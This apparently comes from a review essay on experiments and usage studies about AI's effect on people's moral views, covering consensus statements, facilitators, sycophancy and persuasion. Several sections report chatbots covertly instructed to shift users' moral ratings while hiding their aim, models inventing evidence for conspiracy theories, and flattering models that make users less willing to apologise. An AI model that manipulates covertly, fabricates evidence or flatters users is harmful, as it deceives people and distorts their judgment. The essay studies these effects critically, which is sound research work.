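Groups that never met moved the same way, which may have been because they were responding to the same good reasons or because they were all using the same AI. The researchers looked for signs that groups moved more when the AI's statements leaned further to one side, and found none. But a slant that affected every group equally would be hard to find this way.

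Not every shift brought people closer together. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, which left the sample split almost evenly between supporters and everyone else.

### Endorsing a statement without sharing values

Suppose a group agrees that "16-year-olds should be able to vote once schools teach politics properly". One member wants young people to have more influence, another cares mostly about better schools, and a third opposes the change and expects that schools will never meet the condition. All three can sincerely endorse the statement without changing their minds about anything. If schools did improve, the members would disagree again.

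Participants using the Habermas Machine often seem to have preferred the group's statement to their own without changing their view. In 66.6% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves, and in 60.3% they said their view had not changed. Both must therefore have been true in more than a quarter of rounds. Some participants may simply have thought the machine wrote better than they did.

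Statements and opinions can even move in opposite directions. When a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of its members on average. Minority views had 29% of the weight in the machine's first statements and 36% in the revised ones, yet group members moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it is the outcome of a fair process, as a form of "settled disagreement". This kind of agreement is often enough for practical decisions. Neighbours can agree on a parking rule without sharing a philosophy of property, and a parliament can pass a law that its members support for incompatible reasons. But it isn't enough for someone who hopes that reflection will lead people to shared values, because those values are supposed to guide decisions that no statement yet covers.

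People can also share values and still reject each other's conclusions, as the Bloomfield Track jurors did before they heard the evidence. A researcher testing whether values have converged therefore has to ask about more than the statement. The researcher could, for example, give each member a new case that the statement doesn't cover, or change a fact that one side's reasons depend on, and see whether the members still agree.

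Some critics object to aiming for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A statement can also win support because it is vague. For example, in another project, Americans voted on principles for an AI, and one they agreed on was that it "should always do the right thing".

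### AI facilitators in live discussions

Later experiments put AI into live conversations, where it has had less effect on agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided real donations among charities in groups of three. Each member privately proposed a division, talked with the group by text for five minutes, and then proposed another. The second of the paper's two studies, with 675 people, compared an AI that summarised the discussion, an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement, and no AI.

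Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but participants preferred having one. The most common reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although measurements of who spoke and how much showed no improvement.

The facilitators also shifted individual charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is a good example of possible drift, because the groups came no closer to agreement than they would have without the AI but agreed on a slightly different allocation. Participants also trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened.

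The facilitators in this experiment joined a conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine wrote statements for people to criticise. The groups already had a strong reason to agree, because those that reached more agreement had more say in how the researchers distributed the $7,200. That may have left the AI little to add.

A milder form of help has had similar results. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Argyle et al., 2023) reports that people rated political conversations more highly when an AI suggested more polite and understanding ways to phrase messages, but their positions did not shift systematically.

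Facilitation looks more useful when a question has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to identify the right candidate from a set. Those with an AI facilitator succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for those without. The charity experiment couldn't have detected any such improvement, because a group's division of money between disaster relief and conservation can't be scored as right or wrong.

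### Asking people which values are wiser

Another approach is to ask people directly about their values instead of inferring them from opinions about policies. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, interviewed 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, to find out which values should guide an AI's answers. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third from someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

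GPT-4 conducted the interviews. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what they would pay attention to when making a choice like this, or about a time when they had lived by the value behind the slogan. It then wrote a card describing the value, which the participant could edit. One card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience, and another about encouraging her to make her own choice. 97% of participants ended up with a card.

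The next stage compared the values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, in a given situation, if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

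The graph counts indirect support as well as direct votes. If people think that A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D also gains from the comparison between A and B. The researchers hoped that this would let relevant experience count without anyone having to appoint experts. In the abortion case, the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one case.

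Participants liked the process. After seeing their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said theirs was in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

Here too, people agreed on how an AI should advise a girl who is considering an abortion, not on whether abortion is wrong. Two people who would vote for opposite abortion laws could both think that a good adviser helps her to talk to someone she trusts. The researchers say that many apparent conflicts of values are really conflicts between slogans. The interviews suggest that some are, but setting the slogans aside also leaves out the question that divides people.

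The graph contained only one small loop, in which the judgments were circular. This is weaker evidence that Americans share an idea of moral progress than it seems, because the arrows cover at most 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, and loops are less likely when most pairs are never compared. GPT-4 also chose which pairs to write about and which value each story should end with. Participants could reject a step but could not propose the opposite one, so some of the order in the graph may come from GPT-4's choices.

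The stories are a more serious problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that GPT-4's biases might affect the result. They could test this by having GPT-4 write a story for each change and another for its reverse, then showing the two stories to different groups. If most people in both groups approved of the change they read about, the graph would be measuring how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

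## Experiments in which AI takes a side or flatters the user

Each of GPT-4's stories about people becoming wiser went in only one direction, but other researchers have given people arguments for opposite sides of the same moral question and compared their final views.

### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used answers that ChatGPT gave two weeks after its launch. They asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed each participant one of six answers, three from each side, along with either the diverting or the bridge version of the trolley problem. Half the answers were attributed to ChatGPT and the rest to a "moral advisor".

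People's judgments leaned towards the advice in both dilemmas, whoever it seemed to come from. In the bridge dilemma, the advice changed which view the majority held.

Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many may have been right, since some will already have agreed with the advice they received. But the advice was randomly assigned, so the two groups' guesses about their unaided judgments should have matched on average, and each group's guesses leaned towards the advice it had read. Asking people whether an AI changed their mind will therefore miss some of its influence.

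Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. These people had presumably read most carefully, so the effect on everyone may be smaller. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, though not on every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who tend to fear being wrong were more open to both kinds of advice, but trust in AI made no difference.

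### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested real conversations and checked the results two weeks later. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment each deserved. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

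After rating an act, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the eight conversations were about the act, and the rest were about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

In the moral conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by pointing out mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by drawing attention to foreseeable harm or the duties of someone's role. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. The instructions also required it to sound neutral, make its points through questions and comparisons, and never reveal its direction, so a user could easily have mistaken it for a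 non-directive AI.

Of the original participants, 47 returned after two weeks. The following averages come from the 26 who had acts in all three conditions:

| Condition | Before | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating below 5, chatbot pushed up | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| First rating above 5, chatbot pushed down | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

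Among all 47, the high ratings fell slightly further, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

Punishment ratings changed little and inconsistently. When the chatbot argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 straight after the conversation and 4.25 two weeks later, but only the two-week change was statistically significant. When it argued for leniency, they did not change significantly. A combined measure showed a modest effect straight after the conversation and none two weeks later. Teng and colleagues note that the instructions targeted immorality ratings, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate judgment. Even so, someone who had come to see an act as much worse would often want a harsher punishment, so these results are a reason to doubt that the conversations changed people's values very deeply.

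Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

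Every push was towards the middle of the scale, so some of the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move closer to the average when people rate again. The average first rating was about 6. If the ratings were as stable as those Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected a week apart, a group averaging 7.49 would fall to about 7.0 without any persuasion, and a group averaging 3.19 would rise to about 4.2. This would account for almost all of the two-week fall and about two-thirds of the rise. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different scenarios and scales.

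Teng and colleagues respond to this objection in their supplementary analyses. They split the acts in the neutral condition into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did, and the difference was significant in both directions. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

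Teng and colleagues' reply is less convincing about the two weeks that followed. High ratings in the neutral condition fell, as regression predicts, while those the chatbot had already lowered held steady. They take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions narrowed. To show a lasting effect, they would need to compare the total change since the first rating in both conditions, for acts that started equally high or low, and they do not report this comparison. Without it, there is little support for their claim that the effect grew stronger over time.

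The immediate effect may not be due to persuasion either, since discussing the manager for five minutes gives people a reason to reconsider their rating. Those who discussed cats instead will probably repeat their earlier rating. In the Google DeepMind experiment, even a non-directive AI led more people to change their ratings than an unrelated video did. A third condition, in which a chatbot discussed the manager without trying to change the rating, would show how much the hidden aim added to the effect.

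If the chatbot works as intended, it would make people agree more. Suppose one person rates the teacher's act 3 and another rates it 8. The chatbot would tell the first about the harm and the second about the pressures on teachers, and their ratings would move closer together. They would converge because somebody chose 5 as the dividing line, not because either of them heard the better argument.

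### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning the direction. They gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles, based on duties, and another utilitarian principles, based on total welfare. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone.

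In half the dilemmas, a harmful act does enough good that a utilitarian would accept it. In the other half it doesn't, so utilitarians and deontologists would both reject it. Researchers can then calculate a separate score for each way of thinking. Suppose someone rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where it does too little good, and in 5 of the 10 where it does enough. Their utilitarian score is the difference between those rates, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their deontological score is the rate at which they reject harm that does enough good, divided by the share of judgments that utilitarian thinking doesn't determine, or 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83.

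The two groups started with almost the same scores. After the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than the other group, and 0.98 lower on utilitarianism. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these differences, because it would affect both groups equally.

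The study by Lyu and colleagues is the best evidence that an AI's moral principles can influence its users for at least two weeks. They interpret the lasting differences as a sign that participants internalised the principles, but this is less clear because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered some of their answers. New dilemmas at the end would have tested this better.

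In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas and then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, restrictions on guns and the death penalty. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores compared with those of people who judged the dilemmas alone, and people with higher scores tended to support nearly all the policies less. Raising people's utilitarian scores had no consistent effect on their policy views.

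The policies come from both the left and the right, so this doesn't look like political persuasion. Lyu and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that people who worry about breaking moral rules may prefer to leave existing law alone. However, the analysis depends on a correlation between deontological scores and policy views, which the experimenters did not control. Caution might lead a person to reject both harmful acts and new laws, even if neither attitude causes the other.

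### Decisions about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice changes what people do when their own money is at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

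On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the AI's advice 5.0 for how convincing it was, compared with 3.5 for human advice, and they found the AI more trustworthy and rational than the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between those who talked to the AI (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40).

The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The reported statistics imply that, compared with no advice, the AI could plausibly have changed the average donation by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1. Donations varied by about the same amount in every condition, with a standard deviation of roughly £24, so there is no sign that either kind of advice made people's donations more or less alike.

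The simplest explanation is that the AI gave people little reason to change. Its instructions described the decision and asked it to stay on topic, without telling it what to recommend. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, however, it adapted to the people it was advising. It named an amount 64% of the time, and these amounts averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

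Teng's and Maier's experiments therefore don't show that AI changes what people say about morality but not what they do, because the experiments differ in other ways too. Only Teng's chatbot tried to change people's answers, and Teng's participants could change a rating without losing anything, while Maier's had to give up possible winnings to donate. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing both a persuasive chatbot and an ordinary one on people who then rate a donation and decide whether to make one. Until someone does, Maier's donation study is better evidence about ordinary advice than about how well moral behaviour resists persuasion.

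### Chatbots that tell users they were right

The AI in the donation study flattered people much more than the human advisers did. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the participant's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. People who thought their adviser agreed with them were less likely to think the adviser was manipulating them.

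Flattery may matter more in a quarrel, where a user who is in the wrong can harm someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts by Reddit users who had described a conflict and been judged in the wrong by other users. On average, 11 language models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had behaved badly in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives, such as a time when they had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business.

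People who received support were more certain that they had been right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.5 in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

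Participants trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Neither making its tone warmer nor telling participants that a person had written the reply changed its effect on their judgments.

These results don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery, because the live conversations had no neutral condition. In a 2025 preprint of the work, Cheng and colleagues report that they instructed the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point difference in certainty could come from the flattering chatbot making people more certain, the critical chatbot making them less certain, or both.

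The critical reply at least agreed with other people's judgment in the imagined conflicts, but nobody knew who was right in the real ones. The critical chatbot would condemn someone who had cut off a violent relative as readily as someone who had snubbed a friend out of spite. Both chatbots were bad guides by Carlsmith's test for suspect persuasion, because either verdict swayed the people who heard it. The experiment is good evidence of path dependence, because people's views of their own behaviour depended on which chatbot they happened to get. To show entrenchment, Cheng and colleagues would also have needed to measure those views before the conversation.

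### Flattery compared with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison, though for a different kind of decision. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. In one moral task, the participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double whatever the participant sent, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided immediately, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

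The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with users and flattered them on average. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Conversations with the ordinary chatbot instead narrowed the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. The effect on moral tasks did not differ significantly from the effect on other tasks. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by less, and the result was not significantly different from having no conversation.

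This is probably because people already know the reasons for what they want to do. If someone plans to keep the $3 and an AI gives them three reasons to keep it and two to share it, the reasons to share may be the only ones they hadn't considered. The simulated users who spiralled into false beliefs lacked this protection because they treated every supporting fact as new evidence.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the conversations outweighed the flattery. This fits the tasks with correct answers, where the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. In tasks that depend on the participant's own preferences, the main evidence is that people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but flattery could also have that effect. Two people who first planned to send $0 and $3, and who both ended near $1.50, may have learned something or may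 simply have accepted the same suggestion.

The AI also knows less about a quarrel than it did about these tasks. It had a full description of the $3 decision, but when someone describes a fight with their brother, it gets only one side, and the most important missing fact may be one that only the brother could supply. An AI that builds on the user's account therefore has less chance of correcting it. An experiment comparing ordinary AI advice about real conflicts with no advice would show whether this makes a difference.

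Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, because their participants compared flattery with condemnation. People may like a moderately agreeable adviser more than one that flatters or condemns them.

### Whether AI persuasion favours the truth

An AI that takes a side would be less worrying if it were more persuasive when it was right. Researchers can test this most easily on factual beliefs. In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes the effect as large and durable, but notes that the study did not compare the model with human persuaders. Boissin, Costello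 and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human.

All these conversations pushed people towards the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in both directions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. The models could make up evidence, except in the version that limited them to accurate claims.

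| Model | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but those arguments produced more of the largest changes in belief. With the first model, belief moved at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people who heard the case against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-5.2 was an exception because it mostly refused to promote the theories. When Costello and colleagues instructed it to do so, belief in them fell by 14 points.

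When GPT-4o was limited to accurate claims, it did not really support a theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in many of these it ended up arguing against the theory. When it did comply, it was less persuasive than without the restriction. But it could still increase belief by choosing true facts that were misleading, as a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can.

Corrections also helped. After the first model had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Among people who had heard only the case against the theory, belief fell further, to 12.1 points below its starting level. The correction addressed specific false claims and did not repeat the full case against the theory, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. It does suggest that correcting bad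 advice may be less effective than giving good advice from the start.

None of this transfers easily to moral questions. A rule against false claims favours the truth about conspiracies because most of the theories were false, and their supporters soon run out of good evidence. But an AI could argue for or against legalising euthanasia for hours without making a false claim, by describing patients who die in pain or patients who feel pressure from their families. Lyu's two chatbots also moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. If there is a moral truth, at least one of them moved people away from it in some of the dilemmas.

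In the conspiracy experiments, the truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. Before and after talking to one of the four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it increased that proportion by no more than 9 points with any model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false.

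## What records of real conversations show

Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask AI when nobody has given them a task, whereas in laboratory studies researchers chose the moral question and often told the AI what to aim for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

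### How often people hand over moral judgments

Sharma and colleagues call it "value judgment distortion" when someone's moral judgments stop being true to their own values. In their example, a person who thinks a forest matters discusses a plan to clear it with an AI and gives in to unnoticed pressure to put economic needs first. They have separate categories for false beliefs, such as thinking the forest is scrubland, and for actions, such as letting the AI draft a public comment that misstates the person's position.

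A transcript rarely shows what someone valued before the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's *potential* for distortion. For values, this mainly means how far the user handed moral judgment over to Claude. A conversation rates "none" if Claude helps the user work out what they care about. It rates "moderate" if the user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right, or if Claude confidently settles one important question, for example by telling an aspiring artist to study engineering because their parents are right about art. It rates "severe" if the user puts Claude's moral judgment above their own, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

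A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as most requests for code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. Anthropic gives these approximate rates, as shares of all 1.5 million conversations:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
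| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For values, this means the sample had about 700 severe conversations and 7,100 moderate ones. The rate must be much higher among people who ask moral questions, since about 40% of all conversations involved software development.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on seven scales, three for potential distortion and four for circumstances that might make it more likely. Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The check was also too small to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 2,100. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one in 300 of the conversations it saw,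 those errors would make up about half of the severe cases for values, and a sample of 50 would probably include none of them. The rates are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The rating rules also leave out an important kind of influence, the reinforcement of views a user already holds. If a user repeatedly condemns a colleague and Claude agrees each time, the conversation is rated "none" for values because the judgment was the user's own. That user may well end up more convinced, so the study could miss a lot of entrenchment. But a conversation in which a user keeps pressing Claude for verdicts on small matters can be rated "mild" even if Claude responds well.

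### What people asked and what Claude told them

To protect privacy, the researchers studied machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. In the groups with potential value judgment distortion, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "do I owe her", and Claude answered with verdicts. It called partners manipulative or toxic, divided the blame for disputes into percentages, and told users to leave or block someone. It most often judged character, usually that of someone in the user's life. Nearly all the users asked for these verdicts, and few disputed them. One summary uses the phrase "you're better at the moral math" to illustrate their trust.

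Most of these users wanted Claude to decide, and it did. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, by contrast, a chatbot secretly steered people who had not asked for its opinion.

Conversations about values also developed differently from those about beliefs. When Claude validated a suspicion, such as that a user's neighbours were spying on them, the user tended to build on it and the conversation usually escalated. Most conversations about values stayed at the same level, as users asked Claude for further verdicts on the same situation.

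Some of those verdicts may have been correct. If a user's partner really was violent, Claude was right to say so, and the user may have ended up clearer about what they would accept. But Claude heard only the user's account, which neither it nor the researchers could check. The study's definition also depends on each person having authentic values that an AI can lead them away from. But if Carlsmith is right that people partly choose their values, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a user's new judgment is authentic.

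Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development.

The potential for distortion was also higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence in 1 in 2,500, and deference to Claude's authority in 1 in 3,900. The association with deference is partly built into the ratings, because nearly the same remark can count toward both. Saying "You know better than me" counts as treating Claude as an authority, and trusting Claude's judgment more than one's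 own counts as handing over moral judgment.

### Regret, ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted values.

This is weak reassurance. Someone can regret a text message within the hour, but a person whose values have changed will usually judge the change by their new values. The altruist who read the egoist novel, for example, would not object to having become an egoist. Nobody measured what these users valued before or after, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone's values changed, even in the 700 severe cases.

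In more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. The share was below average where Opus 4.5, used as a classifier, detected signs that a user's values or actions had been distorted. But regret was one of those signs, so low ratings were almost inevitable. The researchers had also found no real example of distorted values on which to test the classifier.

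People may like verdicts because they are useful, but training a model only to earn a thumbs up could teach it to give more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a more careful scoring model would prevent this. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over users' judgment, then selected the replies that scored highest on a model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This made little difference to how often Claude took over users' judgment.

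In the conversations with feedback, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before then is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the increase took several months. Personal topics also became more common, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. As models improved, fewer people would also have used the thumbs-down button to complain about failed tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those with feedback.

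A later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, measured some of the flattery that the ratings for values leave out. Anthropic analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the main result, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance. The figure was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of such guidance, it was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. An AI's tendency to entrench its users' views can change considerably from one version to the next, so findings about older models are a poor guide to newer ones.

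### Whether users' topics became less varied

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model that predicts people will come to think alike if they and an AI keep learning from each other. They looked for early signs of this in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a website that offered free access.

The study used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and arranged them in a tree that groups specific concepts into broader clusters. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

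To measure diversity, take two concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and this cluster has S, then:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if every concept is the same. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair belonged to a cluster of 1,000.

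The average weights closely related pairs very heavily. If 99% of pairs were completely unrelated and 1% were the same concept twice, the score would be 0.33. The diversity score could therefore fall sharply because a few concepts came up more often, even if everything else was as varied as before. Qiu and colleagues reduced this risk by removing 97,809 conversations that looked automated, and they repeated the analysis with other measures.

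Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt this fully explains such a large difference on these subjects. They suggest diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones, perhaps partly because people who found the chatbot's answers dull stopped using it.

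The dates when the website switched to a new version of GPT provide better evidence. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of these dates suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches that Qiu and colleagues could test. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, though, four of the five other measures showed no statistically significant change, and one of those leaned upwards.

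A new version might also attract different people to the site, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and checked whether each person's own concepts became less varied after more updates, allowing for the passage of time. All six measures pointed that way, but only two were statistically significant. The main one, based on 181 users, fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). These results make it less likely that a change in the site's users is the full explanation, though data from a few hundred heavy users can't show what happened to the other 99%.

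Even if the new versions did reduce diversity, this would not show that they had done so by learning from users' opinions. A new version might reduce diversity just by answering differently. For example, if it mentioned human rights more often, users would probably do the same in their next messages.

The larger problem is that the measure records what people talk about, not which side they take. Supporters and opponents of abortion both mention abortion, so a community that argued about nothing else could split into two hostile camps while its diversity score fell towards zero. The WildChat results are some evidence that chatbots narrow what people discuss, but almost no evidence about whether people's values converge.

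### Who asks AI for moral advice

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain which AI advisers they would use for a series of imagined tasks. Participants rejected every chatbot in 12% of choices about which to consult, compared with 38% when the chatbot would act on their behalf. The participants came from a website for paid online studies, so they probably use AI more than most people.

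In a study by Park and colleagues, not everyone wanted an adviser that agreed with them. The researchers used a questionnaire to find out which values each person ranked highest, then showed them three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between a promotion and time with their children. For someone who puts family first, one chatbot might recommend keeping the family time because being present matters, another might recommend it because it leaves them free for a bigger job later, and a third might recommend the promotion because the money would help the children. People most often wanted to consult the third kind of chatbot, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices).

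This is slight evidence against the worry that people will only choose advisers who confirm their views. However, Park and colleagues inferred the "opposite" decision from the questionnaire, not from what participants would have done, so some may have picked advice they already agreed with. The chatbot participants preferred also did not question their values, and could have strengthened those values while changing the decision.

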